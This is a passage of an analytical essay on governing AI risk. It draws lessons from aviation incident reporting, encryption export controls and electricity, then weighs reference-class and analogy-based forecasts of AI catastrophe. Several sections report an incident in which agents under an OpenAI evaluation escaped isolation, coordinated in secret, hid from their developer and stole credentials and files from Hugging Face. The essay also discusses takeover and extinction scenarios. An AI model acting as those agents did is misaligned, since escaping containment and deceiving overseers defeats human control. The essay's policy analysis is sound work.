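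The industry also collects reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident at the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to fill this gap. According to *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025), pilots and air traffic controllers can use it without fear of discipline except in cases of gross negligence. NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports, because pilots did not trust the FAA to do so.

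These arrangements can still fail. The FAA let Boeing staff do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and Boeing downplayed new software that could push the aircraft's nose down. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying after a crash in October 2018, and a second crash in March 2019 brought the death toll to 346. A company that knows far more than its regulator can undermine certification, and the knowledge gap is even wider with AI companies.

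### Which parts need survivable accidents?

Aviation became safe partly because nearly everyone in the world survived each crash and could learn from it. It takes many flights to show that crashes are rare. If the chance of a crash is p per flight, the chance of n flights without one is about e^(−np). If p were one in a million, the chance of three million flights without a crash would be about e^(−3), or 5%, so such a record would be good evidence that the true rate is lower. The world's airlines make that many flights in about a month.

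To get equally good evidence that fewer than one in 1,000 new frontier AI models would cause a permanent catastrophe, researchers would need to observe about 3,000 models without one. If companies released 30 a year, this would take a century, and the early models would be a poor guide to the later ones. The test also could not continue after a failure, because the catastrophe would be permanent.

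Accident investigation depends most on failures being survivable, since it starts only after something has gone wrong. Certification can come before the first flight, but its standards draw on earlier crashes and on measurements of how often parts fail. The figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is believable only because engineers have tested the parts and understand how they interact. AI has no comparable theory, so engineers would know least about how to certify it against unsurvivable failures, where certification is needed most because investigation would come too late.

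People can collect near-miss reports before a disaster happens, but the reports help to prevent one only if near misses and disasters have the same causes, which isn't always true. On an oil rig, habits that prevent falls don't necessarily prevent a blowout. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, managers were on board to celebrate seven years without a serious injury to a worker.

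The attack on Hugging Face was survivable, so developers can study what the agents did and fix some of the causes. The agents escaped their isolation, coordinated in secret and continued after recognising that they were doing wrong, and a much worse loss of control might involve all three behaviours. But an AI system that behaved well until nobody could stop it would produce no near misses to study, and its long record of safe operation would be falsely reassuring. Aviation's methods are therefore a good precedent for reducing the many failures that people can recover from, but a much weaker one for preventing a single failure that they can't.

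### What AI incident reporting could borrow

Proposals for AI that draw on aviation mostly borrow its systems for reporting and investigating incidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the European Union should separate the reporting of AI incidents from legal liability and set up independent investigators. It adds that operators, regulators and investigators need to belong to different institutions, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to a 2014 European aviation regulation that makes some reports mandatory and others voluntary, and protects the people who make them. It suggests that the EU's AI Act could do the same.

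The first difficulty is deciding what to report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely used system for recording near misses in AI. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened, such as a death or serious damage to property. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for most other cases. California's law is a little broader. Even if nobody has been hurt, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

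It isn't clear that either law would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Nobody died and no power grid failed, so the attack would probably meet the European definition only if stolen credentials and files counted as serious harm to property. California's law exempts deception in an evaluation designed to produce it. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to test hacking, and lawyers could argue about whether that included hiding from OpenAI. An aviation-style system would call for a report before these questions were settled.

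Confidentiality would also be harder to provide. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests using categories broad enough that each contains many reports, so that outsiders can't identify the source. This works when there are thousands of pilots, but only a few companies train the most advanced models, and a report detailed enough to be useful would often reveal which company it was about. Confidentiality might still protect individual employees, who are often the best sources. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. At OpenAI, staff looked into the agents' message board weeks before the attack, but they had no outside reporting system like NASA's to use.

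Independent investigation would be the largest change. METR's researchers needed OpenAI's invitation to examine the Hugging Face attack, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate without an airline's permission and demand records and testimony. Voluntary databases cannot replace these powers. *From Incidents to Insights* notes that the public AI Incident Database covers cases ranging from patrol robots to a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders, but has no investigators.

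### Why America's encryption controls failed

Until the 1970s governments did almost all serious work on encryption. Academics then invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, feared losing access to them. According to Vermeer, the agency tried to stop public funding for the research and told an engineering society that a conference on cryptography would break arms export rules. After bad publicity and hearings in Congress, the agency negotiated with academics in 1979, and they accepted a limited review of their work.

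This agreement broke down as businesses began to need encryption. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, and for much of the 1990s companies could freely export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. In 1995 a French student found one such key in eight days by trying possible values on spare computers. American customers could buy products with 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

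US export controls did not stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. His supporters later printed PGP's source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers. The government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while officials held a spare key, but hardly anyone wanted to buy it.

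In 1996 a National Research Council report concluded that the benefits of wider use of encryption outweighed the drawbacks. American software companies were losing sales to foreign rivals, and courts were starting to treat source code as protected speech. The US government had dropped most of its export restrictions on encryption by 2000.

Vermeer thinks the controls very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although the people the NSA worried about most could still get it. The controls were meant to protect national security, but they also made ordinary Americans easier to spy on. Some software kept its weak export mode long after the rules ended, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

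### Are openly released AI models like encryption?

Vermeer draws the broad lesson that policymakers should be wary of any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The comparison with PGP is close once a company has published the weights, because people can copy them just as easily and no government can recall them. American limits would also be less effective if foreign companies published equally good models.

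Before publication, an advanced AI model is easier to control than encryption software was. One programmer could write the encryption program PGP at home from published mathematics, but training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so a government knows which few companies to regulate. The AI export rule that the US government cancelled in 2025 would have used this opportunity only in part, because it covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted models whose weights were published.

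Encryption mainly protects the person using it, so weakening it left people exposed to criminals, whereas an AI model that can find and exploit software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Delaying such a model's release by six months could give defenders time to repair those flaws, if they had access to it first. Delaying encryption gave ordinary users no comparable benefit. But a government that restricted every capable model would repeat the NSA's mistake, because many people use open models for harmless work and to study AI safety.

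American courts might also treat a model's weights differently from source code, because a programmer can read code to learn how a program works, but almost nobody learns anything by reading the billions of numbers that make up the weights.

The encryption case is therefore a strong argument against trying to recall published models, but a weak one against testing dangerous models before publication.

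### Electricity and "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology whose effects took decades to appear. Newport, in *On the Dynamo and Email*, summarises the best-known explanation for the delay, from the economist Paul David. Around 1900 a typical factory had one large steam engine that drove every machine through overhead shafts and belts. Owners who switched to electricity often just replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. The real gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor, which let them arrange the factory around the work. That change required new buildings, new habits and a lot of money.

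In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restate their argument that AI affects society only after people have turned a model into a product, learned to use it, and changed their organisations and laws. They argue that each step takes time, however good the model is, which gives society many opportunities to shape the results. They want policy to focus on these later steps. They don't mean that AI will be unimportant or that its progress is about to stop.

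Prospect gives two good examples of slow adoption. Hospital software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and self-driving cars both spread much more slowly than early demonstrations suggested. McElheran (2025) found that American manufacturers who adopted AI between 2017 and 2021 did worse at first and better later, which largely fits David's account.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing access with use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. Narayanan reports in a slide deck, *AI as Normal Technology*, that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

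### Adoption by late 2026

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives more recent figures. By the second quarter of 2026, 45% of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33% in mid-2024. By October, 24% of businesses with employees used AI for some purpose.

How fast AI has spread, compared with earlier technologies, depends on the starting date. Esposito and Zhang count from the first usable product, which they take to be GPT-2 in 2019 for AI and the first mass-market computers in 1977. Seven years after those dates, 45% of workers were using AI and 25% were using computers. The internet had reached 42% after about six years, so on this count AI's spread is fast but not unprecedented. But few people had heard of GPT-2. If the count starts with ChatGPT in 2022 and the IBM PC in 1981, AI took under four years to reach 45%, while computers took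 about three years to reach 25% and about 12 to reach 46%.

AI can spread faster than electricity did in factories because people already own the devices they need to use it, whereas a factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and rewire the building. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that 80% of students at one elite American college had adopted generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, and lists free access and students' existing devices among the reasons.

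So far, the economic effects fit the slower view better. Esposito and Zhang found that, up to early 2026, industries more exposed to AI had not lost noticeably more payroll jobs than others. In their model, a sudden large improvement in AI would have cut paid hours by 4.6% at once, while the same improvement spread over seven years would cut them by only about 0.2% at the lowest point. The data rule out the sudden version but fit both the gradual one and no effect. Some groups may already be affected, though. Esposito and Zhang cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations.

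These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor on jobs and productivity in the near term, but they are weaker evidence about more capable systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the opposing argument, that an AI system able to learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems could remove some of the delays. Electric motors, by contrast, could not redesign the factories they powered. Still, even an AI system that could quickly redesign a hospital would have to wait for regulators, builders and patients.

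Slow adoption also gives little reassurance about accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test inside OpenAI, so the harm did not depend on any customer adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running an agent with a route to the internet is a form of deployment, and that better isolation and monitoring would have prevented the attack. That reply is fair and fits their preference for limits outside the AI system, but it is harder to reconcile with their view that controlling AI systems does not seem particularly difficult.

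Societies adapted to electricity partly by learning from deaths. In October 1889, a lineman named John Feeks was electrocuted on overhead wires in Manhattan in front of a crowd. Electric companies had been using court injunctions to resist regulation, but after the public outcry the city began cutting down dangerous wires. Insurers and engineers agreed on a national safety code in 1897. Adapting took years, but the technology changed slowly enough for the rules to catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. Self-improvement might not make businesses adopt AI much sooner, but it would leave developers less time to fix their safeguards between model generations.

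## Can past events give a probability of AI catastrophe?

Reference-class forecasting uses many past cases, whereas an analogy usually relies on one. The forecaster picks a set of past cases that resemble the new one, called a reference class, and counts how often the outcome occurred among them. The forecaster starts with that frequency, called the base rate, and adjusts it for whatever is unusual about the new case. If 30 of a city's last 100 building projects ran badly over budget, a planner should start with an estimate near 30% for the next one, even if its plans look sound.

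In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) applies this method to advanced AI. He cites Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who argued in 1993 that such an "outside view" is much more likely to be realistic than reasoning from the details of a plan. He also cites the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who reports that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate.

Every event belongs to many classes, though, and different classes can give different probabilities. Someone starting a company, for example, could look at the success rate of startups, of all new businesses, or of startups in their own social circle (Sempere, 2023, *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*). *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) quotes a harder case from Tetlock. In 2015 no country had ever left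 the euro, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

The term "base rate" can make this choice easy to miss. Metaculus' *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* points out that Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky used it for a fact about a population, such as how many people have a disease. Forecasters now also use it for how often something has happened in history, which requires them to decide what belongs in the population.

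### Eleven catastrophes since 1500

Steinhardt (2022), in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, used Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters to count events that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. He found 11 since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. An event of that size today would kill about 80 million people. He puts the rate for events that kill 10% of humanity at about 0.2% a year, or 5% over 25 years.

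In Steinhardt's data, a catastrophe ten times as deadly is about a tenth as common. He does not extend this pattern to extinction, and there is little reason to think it would hold that far. All 11 catastrophes were epidemics, wars or famines, which usually get less deadly as the population falls, because a disease has fewer people to infect and the survivors of a famine have fewer people to feed. If the pattern did hold, extinction would have a probability of 0.02% a year, or about 1% in fifty years.

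The count is also uncertain. Recorded catastrophes become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Steinhardt thinks the earlier records are incomplete, because even famines follow this pattern, although better farming should have made them rarer. A yearly rate also assumes that calendar time is the right measure. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the 19 centuries before, so if danger grows with the economy, the yearly rate should have risen steeply. Steinhardt raises this possibility but doesn't think his data fit it.

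None of the 11 came mainly from a new technology, which he counts as evidence against an AI catastrophe. He then sorts the causes of past catastrophes and extinctions into three kinds: things that were very large from the start, like a change in climate; things that could copy themselves, like a pathogen; and groups of people who coordinated, like an army. AI systems may be able to copy themselves and to coordinate, so he adds ten percentage points to the 5% risk over 25 years that he gets from the historical count. Two thirds of his 15% total therefore comes from an argument about how AI works.

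### Freitas-Groff's classes

Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the risk of extinction itself. His study won a second prize in a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. The table gives his figures for the chance of human extinction within fifty years.

| Reference class | What he used | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that died out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
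| Earlier inventions | Threatening inventions, none of which caused extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Product defects | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat, and estimated deaths | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Deaths in reported incidents, extrapolated | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats | Estimates for asteroids, bioterrorism and others | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |
| States and companies | Share of the world's resources they control | None given | None given |

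The averages differ by a factor of more than 1,000, so the result depends heavily on the weights. Within a class, Freitas-Groff gives estimates equal weight unless two are nearly the same or he finds one especially convincing. Across classes, he gives the most weight to newly capable species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the others. He describes the weights as judgement calls and invites readers to change them in his spreadsheet.

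Overall, he puts the chance that AI causes extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with an average between 0.03% and 4%. Those two averages match his fifty-year figures, most of which start from the arrival of superhuman AI, so they are safer to read as the risk in the fifty years after it arrives. If it arrived in 2060, much less of that risk would fall before 2070.

The gap between 0.03% and 4% comes from averaging the same estimates in two ways. If one class gives 10% and another gives 0.001%, their ordinary average is about 5%, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 0.1%. Some forecasters recommend a version of the geometric mean for combining several people's forecasts. But if only one of the two classes is right, and each is equally likely to be, the overall risk is the ordinary average. That seems closer to the situation here, and an ordinary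 average depends mostly on the highest estimates.

One of the highest figures, 58.5% for product defects, is easy to dismiss because it is the share of car models recalled within fifty years, and a recall is not a catastrophe. Freitas-Groff finds this class uninformative and the record of AI incidents even less informative, because AI systems had killed people in at most a few dozen incidents and none of the statistical curves he tried fitted the data. Adding the attack on Hugging Face to that record would not have helped, since nobody died in it.

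The figures for known extinction threats are low, and he expects them to be too low for AI because, unlike an asteroid, a system that pursues goals could hunt down survivors. A base rate is also only a starting point, and nobody can adjust one for AI the way astronomers can for asteroids. They have tracked nearly all the largest asteroids, so the chance that one hits the Earth this century is about a hundred times lower than in an average century.

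The study includes states and companies because each combines many people's minds and so might count as more intelligent than any one person. Government spending is about 44% of the American economy, and companies hold more than half of the world's assets. From this reference class and others, Freitas-Groff estimates that AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources people now have. He explains in the comments on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* that this estimate measures how much of the future's value will depend on what AI systems do, and that people might still be directing those systems, so it is not a probability of disaster.

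### The species that humans wiped out

The only reference class that gives a high probability of extinction is humans' effect on other animals. After humans arrived, about half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths and giant sloths) died out, as did two thirds of megafauna genera (groups of related species). If AI did to people what people did to megafauna, the risk of extinction would be 50% or more.

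Freitas-Groff also calculates lower figures. Humans are one of eight living great ape species, and as far as he knows the other seven have caused no extinctions. Dividing 50% by eight gives 6%, and dividing it by the roughly 450 primate species gives 0.1%. For genera, he divides 67% by the four great ape genera and gets 17%, the top of his overall range.

Whether to divide depends on what made humans so destructive. If any species with general intelligence would have done the same, then AI should be compared with humans alone. If humans were unusual even among intelligent animals, the lower figures from dividing are better. Freitas-Groff quotes Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. People who expect AI to far exceed human intelligence will probably choose not to divide.

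But these figures come from essentially one event, the spread of humans around the world, so they are not frequencies in the usual sense. The 50% is the share of that event's potential victims that died out. An insurer, by contrast, can count how many of thousands of drivers crashed. We would need to see many intelligent species arise to know how often one destroys the others.

The 50% also depends on a large assumption about speed. The megafauna extinctions in Freitas-Groff's data took about 36,000 years. If the losses had been spread evenly, a species would have had about a 0.1% chance of dying out in any fifty-year period. To get a high figure for AI, he has to assume that it could do in fifty years what took humans tens of thousands. He measures time by computation, and estimates that within fifty years AI would have done as much computing as all human brains had done by the time the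 megafauna died out. He gives this assumption half the weight and gives the other half to calendar time, for which he sets the human-based extinction figures to zero.

The comparison with AI also depends on why the extinctions happened. Steinhardt explains that most predators don't wipe out their prey because they starve when it becomes scarce, but humans ate so many different things that they could hunt one species to extinction and live on others. Freitas-Groff reports that 11% to 26% of megafauna died out in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had evolved alongside humans, compared with 62% to 80% in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly. He suggests that a sudden jump in AI might similarly be more dangerous than gradual progress. But even slow progress would give people only years or decades to adapt, while the animals of Africa had hundreds of thousands of years.

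Freitas-Groff acknowledges that AI would not kill by hunting or disease, but thinks both cases involve something powerful using resources without regard for its neighbours. The megafauna figures apply to AI only if it would have the same disregard, so they can't help settle whether it would.

One commenter suggested a closer comparison, with the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared. Freitas-Groff had looked into this and thought that perhaps one of about 18 (about 6%), the Neanderthals, died out because of our species. He left the comparison out because the evidence was too unclear. Climate change may have killed most of the others, and some interbred with *Homo sapiens* instead of dying out.

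### Counting inventions

Freitas-Groff thinks earlier inventions are the most obvious class to compare superhuman AI with. People have made many things that someone might have expected to end humanity, and none of them did. He turns this record into a probability using Bayes' rule, which combines a starting belief, called a prior, with the evidence.

His prior is a standard one for an unknown rate, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution. It spreads belief over every possible rate from 0 to 100%, with more near the two ends, and its average is 50%. After n threatening inventions that caused no extinction, the estimate for the next one is:

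0.5 / (n + 1)

For n = 10 this is about 4.5%, and for n = 100 about 0.5%. Freitas-Groff gets almost exactly these figures for the first ten years after an invention, the higher by counting broad categories of invention and the lower by counting inventions separately.

How we count inventions therefore changes the answer about ninefold, and there is no correct way to count them. The atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb could count as one invention or two. Freitas-Groff included an invention if he could think of a story in which it caused something like extinction, and another person would think of different stories. Many of the inventions also could not have killed everyone, whatever people feared at the time, so the fact that they didn't is weak evidence about a technology that might be able to.

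The prior matters at least as much as the count. The formula gives 50% when the count is zero, so someone using it would have given the first threatening invention in history an even chance of ending humanity. The next table compares his prior with two others.

| Prior | Before any evidence | After 10 safe inventions | After 100 safe inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
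| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 10% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

No invention has caused extinction, so the numerator of the estimate comes entirely from the prior. More safe inventions lower the estimate, but if two people hold their priors equally firmly, the one who starts with a lower probability will also end with a lower one. Freitas-Groff thinks the results from his own prior are too high because he started at 50% and ignored everything else he knew.

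He also does a calculation that needs no prior. If each invention had a chance q of causing extinction, the chance that n of them would all be safe is (1 − q)ⁿ. For ten inventions this falls below 1% once q is above 37%, and for 100 inventions once q is above 4.5%. The record of survival is therefore evidence against a very high risk per invention, though only survivors could have observed it. It can't be used to distinguish a risk of 1% from one in a million.

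### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can justify a probability of extinction from AI well enough for governments to rely on it. They think a forecaster cannot persuade a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or personal judgement backed by a good track record.

They admit that no event has a perfect reference class, and that how well a class fits is a matter of degree. They suggest that the choice of class might change an estimate for car accidents by 20%. But they think extinction caused by AI is less like anything in the past than even the collapse of the Soviet Union was. They say we can't learn from animal extinctions whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This is a fair criticism of Freitas-Groff's species class, which covers only what happens after the new species has appeared.

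Theory can sometimes replace past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger, rarer ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin the world's harvests. Researchers have estimated how much computing human-level AI might need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates much weaker than those used for asteroids. The estimates also don't cover whether people would keep control of such AI.

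Estimates therefore rest on judgement, and forecasters disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on other questions, gave 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, although they argued for months and could earn money by persuading others. Estimates also depend on which forecasters are chosen. Sempere says his own forecasting group expects more dramatic change from AI than the tournament's forecasters did.

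Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records can show whom to believe. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. If events of every probability were equally common, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to expose the error under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

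The calculation is correct for that mixture of events, but they overstate the problem when they call such errors undetectable. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events and those forecasts were accurate, there would be less than a 1% chance that none of the events happened. Researchers could therefore test forecasters using only rare events. They could not run such a test on human extinctions, however, and someone who is good at judging rare floods or coups may be no good at judging AI.

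### Replies to the objection

The podcast *Doom Debates* replied within days in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accusing Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability can express how strongly someone believes something. This misses their point, because they accept that people can give probabilities for unique events. They object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of numbers with so little evidence behind them.

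Hickman (2024) makes a better reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She works for the forecasting site Metaculus but was giving her own views. She says everyone relies on forecasts, including people who avoid numbers. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. She thinks numbers make such claims clearer and show what would change someone's mind.

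Her example shows this, partly by accident. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and sees a 1% chance that a cyberattack using AI will shut down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise the risk to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times what the person claimed. Nobody could have found the mistake if the person had only called the risk "negligible" and the attack "unlikely".

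Hickman also sees value in tracking how forecasts change. Metaculus forecasters gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. But these forecasters could learn from earlier Russian attacks, and they found out within weeks who was right. Forecasts of extinction can also change over time, but without anyone learning whether they have become more accurate.

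Evidence like the incidents of 2026 should change such forecasts, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. If an attack like the one on Hugging Face were twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, a person who had thought the risk was 1% should now think it is about 2%. Someone who thought such attacks were equally likely in both worlds should not change their estimate. Nobody has measured the ratio of these two likelihoods, so people with different theories about AI can reasonably still disagree widely about the risk after seeing the same attack.

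Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster, argues more modestly that a loose comparison between superintelligent AI and earlier inventions is better than none, but that any realistic forecast of something so new should be highly uncertain. Freitas-Groff thinks even his wide range is useful, because it counts against both the view that the risk is vanishingly small and the view that extinction is nearly certain. That is true for people who rely on past frequencies, but someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain usually relies on an argument about how AI systems will behave, and could still believe that after accepting every number in his study as a starting point. Freitas-Groff's own final estimates were also higher than those from his reference classes.

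### Do governments need a number?

A government deciding whether to restrict AI has to estimate the risk, because doing nothing is also a choice. Suppose a safety rule would cost $50 billion and reduce the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year, the rule is worth its cost when the risk is above 0.5%. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert's estimate was above that threshold and the median superforecaster's was below it. Since extinction would surely cost more than one year's output, the true threshold would be lower. If the loss were ten times as large, the threshold would be 0.05%, and both median estimates would justify the rule.

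Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when the possible loss is enormous, this kind of calculation can justify extreme measures even if the probability is tiny, and nobody can show whether the probability is right. They want governments to choose policies that help across a range of estimates, including a negligible one, and they put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others. A reader of their essay replied that the same uncertainty means the risk could be high, so governments should also check that their policies would be good enough in that case.

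Requiring companies to report serious incidents might pass both tests, because it costs little and would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone's survival. Halting the development of more capable systems would not, because it would cost a great deal if the risk were negligible. A government would have to decide how likely catastrophe is before ordering a halt, and past frequencies are consistent with probabilities above or below almost any threshold it might set.

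## How accurate are judgements made by analogy?

When people can't answer a question from past frequencies, they often rely on a single case that seems similar. The US Environmental Protection Agency did this when it approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine. Officials judged Milford Haven, a port in Wales, to be the most comparable site and relied on it alone. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show it was safe. Ten years later the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near there and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

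In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, forecasting researchers Green and Armstrong (2004) suspect that people usually stop searching once they find an analogy that supports their forecast. The two researchers found little earlier evidence on whether analogies make forecasts more accurate. In one study, 123 people estimated when they would finish a computer assignment, and most were too optimistic. Participants who had first recalled similar tasks were about twice as likely to finish by the time they had estimated.

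### Green and Armstrong's experiment

Green and Armstrong tested a procedure they called structured analogies:

1. An organiser writes a short description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes.
2. The organiser recruits experts who are likely to know of similar cases, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as they can.
4. The expert lists how each case resembles the new one and differs from it, rates the similarity from 0 to 10, and says which of the possible outcomes the case matches.
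5. The organiser derives a forecast from these answers using a fixed rule. Green and Armstrong took the outcome of whichever case the expert had rated most similar.

For example, one expert considered a hostile bid by one telephone company for another. The expert listed three analogies and rated their similarity to the bid: a bank takeover (8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover had succeeded at about the price first offered, so the forecast was that the telephone bid would too. The bidder bought only the other company's mobile business, an outcome that matched the merger of two facilities, which the expert had rated least similar.

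The experiment used eight real conflicts, with names and details disguised where experts might have recognised them. One was a 1975 dispute in which Iraq threatened to bomb a Syrian dam on the Euphrates. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for each conflict. The last column comes from a separate study of role-play, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005).

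| Conflict | Possible outcomes | Experts, unaided | Experts, structured analogies | Students, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telephone company | 4 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Artists' sit-in for government money | 6 | 10 | 27 | 29 |
| Sports players' demand for 55% of revenue | 4 | 18 | 57 | 60 |
| Employee's complaint about her job grade | 4 | 31 | 36 | 60 |
| Manufacturer's investment in new technology | 3 | 36 | 38 | 59 |
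| Appliance maker's offer to a supermarket chain | 3 | 38 | 50 | 75 |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over water | 3 | 50 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 3 | 73 | 57 | 82 |
| Average | | 32 | 46 | 62 |

Unaided experts did little better than random guessing, which would have been right 28% of the time. Structured analogies raised experts' accuracy to 46%. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), the journal version, reports the same averages.

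The exception was the nurses' dispute, in which nurses in New Zealand asked for more pay after specialist nurses and junior doctors received large increases. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 8 times out of 14 (57%), and those from unaided experts 11 times out of 15 (73%). The difference may well have been due to chance. Another possibility is that the dispute itself made the likely result fairly clear, and that thinking about other disputes distracted people from it.

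Accuracy depended heavily on how many analogies an expert could think of. Experts with only one were right 38% of the time, hardly more than those with none (34%). Those with two or more were right 56% of the time, rising to 60% if they also had direct experience of the case they rated most similar. But experts with five or more years of experience in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less.

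After the experts had listed their analogies, Green and Armstrong also asked them for their own predictions. These were right 42% of the time, slightly less often than the rule. In 22 cases, the experts' predictions contradicted their own analogies. Only 25% of those predictions were right, while the rule would have been right in 45% of the same cases.

### How much can we trust the result?

The experiment produced about 200 forecasts, but they covered only eight conflicts, and most of the improvement came from two of them, the players' pay demand and the water dispute. Without those two, the average gain falls from 14 percentage points to about 5.

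The gain could also be luck. If structured analogies made no difference, the gap between the two methods would be equally likely to favour either one in each conflict. The eight gaps could then fall in 256 ways (2⁸), and 11 of them, about 4%, would give an average gain at least as large as the one observed. Green and Armstrong report this 4% figure, but they counted only gains. Including equally large losses would double the count to 22, or about 9%, which many researchers would call suggestive at best.

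For most of the study, Green and Armstrong did not randomly assign experts to the two methods. They thought this unnecessary because they wanted expertise, not a representative sample. But structured analogies took more effort and fewer people replied when asked to use them, so those who did may have been unusually keen or well informed. The 60% figure is particularly uncertain because it comes from 23 forecasts. Even if they were all independent, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The experts who knew several cases at first hand may also have been better forecasters whichever method they used.

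Green and Armstrong asked experts to use analogies, but some could think of none, and their forecasts made up 44 of the 106 counted as unaided. Counting them this way was reasonable and slightly favoured the unaided group. But it means that the 46% figure covers only experts who had thought of an analogy, which is the most important limit when applying the result to AI.

About 31% of the forecasts from people asked to use structured analogies therefore came from experts who could not use the method, even though they were forecasting strikes, takeovers and border disputes, which happen often. Someone forecasting whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe may have much the same problem. They can list past cases, as earlier sections have done, but none in which people lost control of a more capable system and the outcome is known. If an expert fills in the form anyway, Green and Armstrong's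 results give no reason to expect the forecast to be better than a guess.

### Why did students acting out the conflicts do better?

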